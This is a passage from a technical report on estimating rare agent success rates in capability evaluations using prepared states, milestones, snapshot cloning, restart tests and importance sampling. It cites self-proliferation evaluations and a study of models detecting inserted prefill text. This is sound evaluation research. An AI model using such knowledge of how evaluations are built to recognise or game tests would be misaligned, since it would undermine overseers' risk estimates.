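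A typical state is a poor starting point when a small share of runs accounts for most successes. The evaluators could build several states, some clean and some flawed, but they would need to know what proportion of runs to start from each. They can learn those proportions only from runs that reached the milestone, and the prepared states were meant to make such runs unnecessary.

### A cleaner workspace or a less informed agent

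A prepared state usually lacks the mistakes an agent makes on the way to a milestone. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how small early errors persist in partial code edits, intermediate tables and retrieved documents, which the agent later reuses as if they were correct. An engineer who builds the workspace from scratch leaves these errors out, which makes V(s*) too high.

An error-free history may help even when there is no workspace. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. At the hundredth turn, the models updated the total correctly much more often after an error-free history than after one with errors. Larger models also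 showed this effect, but models that reasoned before answering did not. For agents built on reasoning models, errors left in the sandbox are probably a bigger concern than errors in the context.

A prepared state can also lack knowledge that the agent would have gained. Suppose the coding agent failed several installations before it got the import working, and learned from them that one library conflicts with the newest version of the package. If a visible test later fails because of that library, the agent knows where to look. A run from the prepared state has to discover the conflict first, which uses up tool calls and makes V(s*) too low.

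Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured how much one such fact can help. In their tasks, an agent had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entries with tools. They froze runs at 319 points where the agent had entered a wrong value, restored each point exactly, and had two other models continue. The models got 66% of the next few entries right when given a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when given a note of the same length that contained no useful information.

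About three quarters of this gain came from the one entry named in the note, so missing knowledge probably does the most harm when the agent needs it soon after the milestone. A single prepared state can be both cleaner and less informed than the states agents reach, and evaluators can't tell from the pass rate which difference affects it more.

### Transcripts that the agent didn't write

The evaluators also have to decide what the agent will read about the earlier stages. They might give it a short summary, or write a transcript in which it appears to have done the work itself, though the transcript then has to match the sandbox.

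Pakhomov and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch between transcript and database in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that agents control by writing code. They froze runs just after the agent's first change to an app's database. They then varied separately whether the database contained the change and whether the transcript showed it as successful.

| Database | Task success after a failure report | Task success after a success report |
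|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 45% | 28% |
| Change present | 38% | 49% |

The failure report also stated that no data had changed, while the success report was an ordinary confirmation, so the difference in wording may explain part of the result. Still, a transcript that reports a successful installation could lower V considerably if the engineer forgot to install a component.

Correcting only the transcript also hurt performance. In the grid tasks, the researchers changed the agent's wrong entry to a correct one in the transcript but left the wrong value in the grid. The models then got 44% of the next entries right, compared with 50% when the transcript showed the mistake.

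A model may also recognise that it did not write the earlier messages attributed to it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences. When asked about the text, the model identified it as foreign in 9–35% of cases, depending on the insertion method, and never misidentified its own text as foreign. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning the insertion. An agent started from a prepared transcript might likewise abandon the plan in that transcript.

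Formatting can reveal an insertion too. In one of these tests, the evaluation software Inspect added hidden tags to saved messages when it reloaded them, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue. Evaluators who clone real runs would also need to check for such tags.

### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used prepared states in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their milestone method divides a task into subtasks that the agent must complete in a fixed order. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) reports that each run started as if the agent had already finished the earlier subtasks, using a human-written "golden" solution.

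Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe how Phuong's team applied the method to self-proliferation, which covers skills such as setting up infrastructure and acquiring resources. The team ran the agent ten times from the prepared state at the start of each milestone. On the task "Implement paper", which had four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs (those without expert help) at every milestone. For both models, the team reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task in one run.

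The bound comes from a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every pass rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, separately for each milestone. After ten failures, the probability density of a pass rate x is proportional to (1 − x)¹⁰. This distribution has a mean of 1/12, and 97.5% of it lies below 0.285. The calculation then multiplies four such rates, treating them as independent, and takes the value below which 97.5% of the products fall. The average product is (1/12)⁴, or about 1 in 21,000.

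Ten failures are weak evidence about any one milestone, since its pass rate could still be more than one in four. The bound on the product of the rates is so low because the product would be large only if several rates were high at once. The calculation also assumes that an agent in a complete run would pass each milestone at the same rate as from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the run.

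### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with the success rates of complete runs on ten tasks, many of them adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The tasks involved using a terminal, running Python code, and solving logic and mathematics problems. Each task had two to eight milestones, and the agent had to submit an intermediate answer at each one. The agents ran on GPT-4o for six tasks and on GPT-3.5 for four. Each task had 100 complete runs and 100 runs per milestone.

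These tests used splitting with a fixed total number of runs per level. Each later run started from the transcript of a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, rather than from a prepared state, and had that run's remaining message allowance.

The researchers graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if it submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted.

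| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of estimate | Strict success rate | Outcome success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a script twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
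| Food sales data | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, nine of the ten success rates fell within the 97.5% interval of the milestone estimate. Under outcome grading, all ten were higher than the estimates, and seven were above the interval's upper limit. In the scavenger hunt, the estimate was half the outcome success rate.

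The difference comes from runs that reached the right answer without passing every milestone as specified. In the scavenger hunt, these made up about 42% of the successful runs. Multiplying the pass rates leaves such runs out, even if every restart is faithful. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which suit the method, and expect larger errors on tasks with many routes, such as debugging a large program. Evaluators who use prepared states face this error as well as the error from the states themselves.

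The script-editing task gives some indication of the second error. Only seven of the 100 initial runs passed its first milestone, all with poor solutions. When the team repeated the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%.

It isn't clear which estimate was closer to the truth. The strict success rate of 1% comes from one success in 100 runs, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5%. Even if the true rate were 0.3%, the top of the lower estimate's range, 100 runs would produce at least one success about a quarter of the time.

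### The transport assumption

To draw conclusions about deployment from pass rates in prepared states, evaluators need what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. Under this assumption, the pass rate from each prepared state is at least as high as the agent's chance of passing that milestone after every history it could have in deployment. The history includes everything the agent remembers, any help from users and the results of all its earlier attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that no route skips a milestone, but Højmark and colleagues found such routes to be common even in sequential tasks.

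A condition on the average history would not be enough. In the paper's example, where a hidden variable decides both milestones, multiplying the pass rates from fresh starts gives r², but the true completion rate is r.

Suppose a single hidden variable decided all four milestones in "Implement paper", as in this example, and each run from a prepared state drew it afresh. The forty failures would then be forty separate tests of r. If we again treat every value of r as equally likely at the start, the 97.5% upper limit on r would be 8.6%, or about 1 in 12. This would also be the limit on the chance of completing the task, more than 200 times the reported bound. Real milestones are unlikely to depend on one another so completely, but we could not tell from the forty failures whether they do.

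Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their set of test runs the audit. Every run in it begins from a prepared state, so the audit does not test the transport assumption. Two agents could have identical pass rates from those states but very different ones after their own earlier work, and no number of additional runs from the same states would reveal the difference. The authors acknowledge this, and their guarantees apply to deployment only if the assumption holds.

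### What a failed attempt erases

Even if the assumption holds, the risk over many attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the forty failures in "Implement paper" to calculate how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

The agent needs 185 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, which is called full reset, and 10 if it keeps every milestone it has passed.

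The calculation is based on the pass rates that could plausibly have produced the forty failures. If all four milestones had a pass rate of 8.8%, forty runs would all fail 2.5% of the time, so the evaluators can't exclude that rate at this confidence level. Under full reset, the agent would then have a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600, of passing all four milestones in a row. A simple bound based on this number allows 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185.

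An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes, however many failures come between them. If each try has an 8.8% chance of success, the probability of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten tries and about 1.2% in eleven, which is over the limit.

Many agents are closer to the second case. If the coding agent fails the visible tests, its package is still installed, and it can try another repair. It may also learn from the failure, which would make its next attempt more likely to succeed than an attempt from the prepared state and violate the transport assumption. A developer who assumed that such an agent fully resets could greatly overestimate how many attempts are safe.

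### The case for prepared states

Prepared states let evaluators study stages that the agent rarely or never reaches alone. Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones one time in ten. Without cloning, it would take about 10,000 complete runs for ten to reach the last stage, while ten short runs from a prepared state would all start there. Splitting reduces the number of runs, but it stops if no run passes the first milestone. In "Implement paper", neither Gemini model passed the first milestone in ten unguided runs, so ten runs of splitting would have told evaluators nothing about the other three.

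Phuong's team also reached later stages by having an expert choose among several candidate responses at each step. The team estimated the agent's unaided success rate from how far down the list of candidates the expert had to go. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated the success rate on all ten of their tasks. Each choice multiplies the estimate by at most one half, even if nearly every candidate would have made progress. For the repeated doubling task, the estimate was 0.4%, although 96% of complete runs succeeded.

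Prepared states are also easy to repeat. An engineer can write a script that builds the sandbox just before each run, with a new login and current data, and avoid most of the work of taking a faithful snapshot. Two models can start from exactly the same point, so the starting point can't explain a difference in their results. A state that one model reached may include reasoning that the other can't read.

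A prepared state is sometimes the right place to start, such as when the concern is that a person will complete the early stages of a dangerous task and give the rest to an agent. Evaluators can then estimate the risk by starting the agent from a state that imitates what the person would hand over, without asking whether the agent could have reached that state alone.

A prepared state s* can also give an upper bound for the whole task if it is favorable enough. For a single complete run, V(s*) must be at least the average of V over the states that runs reach. To meet this condition, evaluators might provide a clean installation, a full budget and notes on everything an agent could have learned. In the example with clean and flawed installations, this would give an upper bound of 0.02 on a true probability of 0.001, which is valid but loose.

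An engineer can intend a state to be generous more easily than they can confirm that it is. They may not know which details help the agent, and a change that looks helpful can hinder it, as when Pakhomov and colleagues corrected the transcript but left the error in the grid.

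## Testing a restart and working without one

Evaluators who clone real runs can test a restart by comparing restored runs with uninterrupted ones. Each time a run reaches the level, they choose at random whether to let it continue or to save it, stop it and resume it from the snapshot. They then compare how often each group reaches the next level. Because the choice is random, any difference between the groups must come from chance or the restart.

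The test should restore runs under the same conditions the clones will face. If snapshots will wait in storage for a day, a test that restores each one after ten seconds won't show the effect of an expired login. If ten clones will start together, the test should also start ten at once, or it will miss any competition between them.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose untouched runs reach the next level with probability a and restored runs with probability b. At 5% significance, the test gives a false alarm in one experiment in twenty when the restart is faithful. At 80% power, it detects a real difference four times in five. Each group then needs about

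n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)]/(a − b)²

runs, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

| Untouched runs that pass | Restored runs that pass | Share lost | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 17% | 1,250 |
| 0.300 | 0.288 | 4% | 23,000 |
| 0.100 | 0.083 | 17% | 4,700 |
| 0.100 | 0.096 | 4% | 87,000 |

These numbers include only runs that reach the level. If one run in ten reaches it, two groups of 1,250 require 25,000 initial runs. A 4% loss at each restart compounds, so five restarts lower the estimate by 18% and ten lower it by 34%.

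Outcome tests can find large faults in a restart, but they can't rule out small ones. Even if 30% of runs pass in both groups of 1,250, the 95% confidence interval allows a relative loss of about 11% per restart. With 23,000 runs per group, it still allows about 3%.

Evaluators can let the parent continue after the snapshot and start one clone beside it, so that each arrival provides both an uninterrupted run and a restored one. If the paired results have correlation r, the test needs about n × (1 − r) pairs, where n is the number of runs each group would need without pairing. With r = 0.2, distinguishing a rate of 0.30 from 0.25 takes 1,000 arrivals instead of 2,500. However, the snapshot is saved during the parent's run too, so this comparison can't detect any harm caused by saving. Detecting that harm requires a third group of runs that are never saved.

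McNemar's test is the standard test for such pairs of yes-or-no results. It uses only the pairs in which one run succeeded and the other failed. *AgentRewind* (2026) applies it to runs with and without the paper's recovery system for agents. In one comparison, the system solved 69 runs that the baseline failed, and the baseline solved six that the system failed. But the paper warns that pairing individual runs makes a test too likely to find a significant difference, and it relies mainly on an analysis by task. For the same reason, all the clones of one parent still count as a single result.

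Restarting the same run several times in a row makes some small losses easier to detect. If each restart cuts the pass rate by a relative 4%, ten restarts reduce it from 0.30 to about 0.20, a drop the evaluators can detect with about 290 runs per group. This works for faults that can happen at every restart, such as random crashes, but not for a background process lost at the first restart, because the other nine can't lose it again.

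### Faults that the outcome test misses

The test measures progress to the next level, but a restart may do harm that appears only later. If a restart spoils clean installations in a way that only the hidden test detects, this test would miss it no matter how many runs were used. The evaluators could follow both groups to the hidden test, but if V is 0.01 at the first level, detecting a fall to 0.005 would take about 4,700 runs per group.

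Rare faults that help the agent, such as the stray solution in the shared folder, are even harder to find this way. If one restore in 1,000 gives the clone a solution, and a clone with a solution always reaches the next level, the pass rate rises from 0.3000 to 0.3007. Detecting that change takes nearly seven million runs per group.

### Comparing the state before and after

Comparing the states themselves takes far fewer runs, since a single restore can reveal a missing file. The evaluators record the details of a paused run, restore it, and check the restored run against that record before the agent takes another step. *Relic* calls this a zero-step resume. It also checks that the restored run has the same plan, sources, model and resource budget, and does not continue if they differ.

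For the coding agent, the comparison should cover:

- all files in the sandbox, with their permissions, including those outside the project directory;
- running processes, open ports, and memory and processor limits;
- the exact tokens of the next request to the model, and any encrypted reasoning;
- the harness's counters and the model version.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a check of this kind in a benchmark of planning tasks. The researchers restored five clones from each saved state and compared their digests, short fingerprints that change if any of the data changes. All 144 checks passed, covering 108 different states. To test the check, the researchers made 45 deliberate changes, such as deleting the last message, and it detected them all.

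Those results don't rule out occasional failures. If restores failed for 2.7% of states, all 108 checks would still pass about one time in twenty. Khan makes the same point about the tests of agent frameworks, where forty runs without a fault are consistent with a fault rate of 9%.

A more serious limit is that comparing clones with one another can't reveal what the snapshot left out. If a database keeps a setting only in memory and the snapshot contains only the disk, all five clones will lack the setting and their digests will match. To detect the omission, the evaluators need to compare the clones with the live parent and include the database's settings in the comparison. Evaluators who overlooked part of the state when designing the snapshot will probably overlook it in the check too.

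*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), a paper on training agents to use graphical interfaces, compares what the agent sees and the task grader's score before and after a restore. The snapshots include the browser's memory, but restoring one closes existing network connections. The paper says these checks don't prove that the states are fully equivalent, or guarantee that the run will continue the same way when outside services or background events are involved.

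State comparison can also flag harmless differences, such as those in process numbers and timestamps, which rarely match in a replay. When it is unclear whether a difference matters, the outcome test can help if that difference would have a large effect.

### Asking restored and untouched runs the same questions

Evaluators can also stop some untouched and some restored runs at the same level and ask the agent about its work. They might ask the coding agent which version of the package it installed, why it chose that version, what it plans to do next and how many tool calls it has left. If untouched runs usually explain the version conflict and restored runs don't, the restart has probably lost some of the agent's reasoning, which a comparison of files wouldn't show.

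The answers vary between samples, so the evaluators have to ask several times. They also have to leave these runs out of the estimate, because the question makes the context different from an ordinary run's.

This method can't detect a difference that the agent doesn't know about, such as an incompatible library that causes trouble only in the hidden test. To look for such differences, the evaluators can run the same read-only commands in both sandboxes. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, runs several checks after each restore, including checks of recorded tool outputs, database values and digests, and lets the model act only after they pass.

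### Repeating the estimate with different levels

Bréhier and colleagues recommend another check, which doesn't require listing what the state contains. If restarts are faithful, the average estimate is the same whatever the progress score, the number of paths or the number of paths discarded per round. Evaluators can repeat the whole procedure with different choices of these, and if the averages still differ after many repetitions, there is an error somewhere in the procedure.

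Varying the number of restarts makes this check more informative. Suppose p = 10⁻⁶ and each restart crashes one clone in ten. The estimate then averages 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ with two restarts and 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ with five. The three extra restarts multiply the estimate by 0.73, or 0.9 per restart, so the evaluators can extend the trend back to zero restarts and recover 10⁻⁶. This assumes that every restart loses the same share of clones, which may not hold if the restarts redraw a hidden variable.

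The check also needs many runs. In batches of 6,000 starts, the scatter is larger than the difference between the two designs. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 17 batches of each design, or about 200,000 starts in all.

Agreement between designs is weaker evidence than disagreement. If every design restarts the same number of times with the same losses, the estimates will agree because they are all equally low. Changing the progress score but not the snapshot's contents may leave the same fault in every version.

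High variance can make estimates from different scores disagree even when the restart is correct. Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle that can travel between two valleys by an upper or a lower route, and estimated the probability of a crossing with 100 paths and several scores. The upper route accounts for about three quarters of the true probability. But when the score was the particle's horizontal position, only about 1% of the repetitions with any successful crossing had one by the upper route.

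These few repetitions produced very large estimates, which made the overall average correct. Over six million repetitions at the lowest temperature in the table, the average was 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but it was 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ without the 1,000 largest results. When the score was distance from the start, the average was 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹, and 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ without the 1,000 largest results. Someone who ran 1,000 repetitions with each score would probably have seen a fivefold difference and suspected a bias, although both versions were unbiased.

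Evaluators should expect the same problem with agents, which can also have several routes to success. Bréhier and colleagues advise repeating the procedure until the confidence intervals from different scores overlap. They also suggest running many repetitions with few paths each, rather than a few repetitions with many paths, because separate repetitions can run at the same time.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tried several progress measures with a method closely related to splitting. In one set of results, seven combinations of measure and settings gave estimates from 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.24 × 10⁻⁴, each with a reported spread larger than the estimate. In results this noisy, an evaluator could easily miss a restart that cut the estimate by a third.

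### Four ways to avoid an unfaithful restart

Evaluators can change the method if the tests reveal a fault they can't repair or if they need more assurance than the tests can give.

| Method | Main assumption | Cost | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone only at complete snapshots | The snapshot contains the whole state at some usable moment | Ordinary splitting, with more variance if clones start late | The agent's success rate, under any restrictions added to make saving possible |
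| Rerun from recorded seeds | The seeds control all the randomness | Every clone repeats its parent's run up to the level | The same success rate as faithful splitting |
| Split over inputs | Each input always gives the same result | A complete run for each input tried | The share of a chosen input distribution that leads to the event |
| Sample whole runs from an altered model | The altered model can produce every successful run, and both models' token probabilities are known | Finding the altered model, then complete runs | The original model's success rate from a fixed starting point |

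### Cloning only where the snapshot is complete

Liu and colleagues let SPROUT resume a run only from points where it has both the disk and the matching context. Together these are nearly the whole state, because SPROUT's harness bans background processes. If a harness allows them, evaluators can include them in the snapshot and take it when no outside request is pending.

SPROUT can ignore all other points because it is searching for a solution. In splitting, dropping a run because it crosses a level when the evaluators can't save everything would bias the estimate. They should let the run continue to the next point where they can, and count its clones the same way as Hodgson and colleagues' late copies.

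*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) gives a formula for how much cloning saves. If the shared beginning takes time B and each continuation takes time C, K separate runs take K(B + C) in total, while K clones take B + KC. For example, if the beginning takes 40 minutes and each continuation takes 20, ten clones take 240 minutes in total instead of 600.

If a run depends throughout on a live service that the evaluators can't copy, waiting won't help unless they replace the service with a simulated one.

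### Rerunning from recorded seeds

Engineers who test closed simulators can return to a state they can't save by replaying the run from the start. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) looked for situations in which ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, would fail to keep two planes apart. They had ACAS X only as a compiled program with hidden internal state. Their simulator took a new random seed at every step and could reset to a fixed starting state. To revisit an earlier point, they reset the simulator and replayed the same seeds in order.

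In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm chooses seeds to find the most likely path to a failure, which engineers can then study. The method doesn't estimate the total probability of failure, which also includes the less likely paths, and there may be many of them. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the same method for ships and divides it into two types, according to how much of its state the simulator exposes.

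Evaluators could return to a state in the same way for splitting. Each clone would start from the beginning with its parent's seeds, reach the level by the same steps, and then continue with new seeds. The restart would be faithful even if nobody knew what the state contained, as long as the seeds and the fixed start determined everything up to the level.

An agent rarely meets that condition. A user's seed doesn't control every source of variation on a model provider's server, nor does it control network delays or changes to a website. Evaluators can come much closer to meeting the condition if they run the model themselves, using software whose results don't depend on batching and a deterministic sandbox. They should still compare every tool result with the parent's. Discarding the reruns that differ would favour runs that are easy to repeat, just as it would with replayed commands.

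How much longer reruns take than snapshots depends on the number of levels. In the first batch of the coding example, 1,000 runs began at the start, 930 at the first level and 1,010 at the second. If the three stretches take equally long, snapshots require running 2,940 stretches. Reruns require 1,000 + 2 × 930 + 3 × 1,010 = 5,890, about twice as many. With six stretches and equal numbers of starts at each level, reruns take 3.5 times as long as snapshots. Both designs still take much less time than direct sampling.

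### Splitting over inputs

Splitting can also work on a model's inputs, without copying a half-finished run. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive responses. They start with random vectors and turn each one into a prompt using a second model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. The tested model always chooses its highest-scoring token, so they treat the response as fixed by the prompt.

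Their procedure has the same arithmetic as splitting with levels:

1. Draw a set of random vectors, run the model on each prompt, and score the responses.
2. Keep a fixed share with the highest scores, and set the first threshold at the lowest score among them.
3. Change the surviving vectors by small random steps, accepting a changed vector only if its response still passes the threshold.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the responses reach the target, then multiply the shares.

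Every response starts from the beginning, so no hidden state can be lost. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to ten open-weight models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. Too few steps would bias the estimate, as with other methods that alter samples in small random steps.

The result is the share of these constructed prompts that cause the behaviour. Eshra and colleagues warn that it doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, and the share changes when a different second model generates the prompts. It also doesn't show whether an agent would succeed once in 1,000 runs from the same prompt. To account for this variation between runs, evaluators would have to treat the run's random seeds as part of the input, which again requires controlling all the randomness.

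*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to a small model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, to estimate the probability that a particular token gets the highest score. Searches over prompts often found no example of the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. Working with activations reduces these failures, but it requires fitting a distribution to the activations. The usual guarantee for splitting then holds only as far as the fitted distribution matches the real one.

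### Sampling whole runs

Direct sampling makes the fewest assumptions, but putting an upper limit of 10⁻⁶ on a task's success probability takes about three million runs without a success. Importance sampling can reduce this number by running a model that succeeds more often and correcting for the change. Yang and colleagues alter the original model's weights to make success more common. They then multiply each success by its probability under the original model and divide by its probability under the altered one.

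*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the probability of a whole response as the product of its token probabilities. For an agent run, the product also includes the probabilities of the responses from the sandbox and outside services. These cancel in the correction if the environment responds to both models' actions in the same way. Suppose the two models differ only in their probability of requesting the older version of the package, which is 0.01 for the original and 0.5 for the altered model. A successful run of the altered model with that request then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a success. This method doesn't require the evaluators to save or restore the sandbox.

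Yang and colleagues tested the method on text generation with GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model of about 2.6 billion parameters, covering more than 300 events, some with probabilities of only 10⁻⁹. For the rarest events in one group, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. Another method, which changed whole responses in small random steps, found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

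The estimates were still imprecise on GPT-2, where the average 95th-percentile error with 128 samples per estimate was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷. Longer runs are harder because small differences between the two models multiply at every token. If the logarithm of the correction has an independent standard deviation of 0.1 per token, its standard deviation over 10,000 tokens is 10, and a handful of runs will dominate the estimate. If the altered model almost never takes a route that matters for the original, most batches will also give an estimate that is too low. Evaluators who only have access to a model through its provider usually can't use this method, because they can't change the model's weights or get all the token probabilities.

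### What evaluators should report

A report of a splitting estimate should describe how the runs were restarted, because readers can't judge the bias from the number of runs. It should list what the snapshot contained and what it left out, and explain why the evaluators think each omission didn't matter. For the coding agent, they might say that they saved the sandbox's disk and memory, the context tokens, the encrypted reasoning and the harness's counters. They might add that they didn't save the package index because every run had a fixed copy from the start.

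People who test restarts should report every restore they attempt. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* recommends counting aborted restores and unreachable states. *SecondChance* separately reports cases in which the model's server rejects the restored history, and counts them as runs that didn't recover.

With these counts, readers can recalculate the estimate under a different rule for failed restores. Suppose two of the 1,940 restores in the first batch never worked, and the evaluators counted them as failed runs. If both were at the second level, counting them as successes instead would raise the total from 88 to 90 and the estimate from 0.00088 to 0.00090. If both were at the first level, each would count as ten final successes, and the estimate would rise to 0.00108.

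An upper bound should also allow for the largest loss that is still plausible after testing. Suppose a task has five restarts, and the splitting results put p_R below 0.0010 with 97.5% confidence. The evaluators tested one level with 1,250 runs per group and found no difference, but a loss of up to 11% is still plausible. If they assume that the other levels are no worse, the compounding bound multiplies the limit by about 1.8, to 0.0018. If they instead tested all five levels separately and got the same result at each, they can combine the tests, and the factor falls to about 1.3 because all five losses are unlikely to be at their limits together. Either way, the final limit has at least 95% confidence.

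The loss in this calculation must be a loss of V. If the evaluators measured only progress to the next level, they need separate evidence that the restart did no harm that would appear later, such as a comparison of the installed files. Without that evidence, they should report the result as an estimate of p_R, the success rate of the interrupted process, and not as an upper bound on p.
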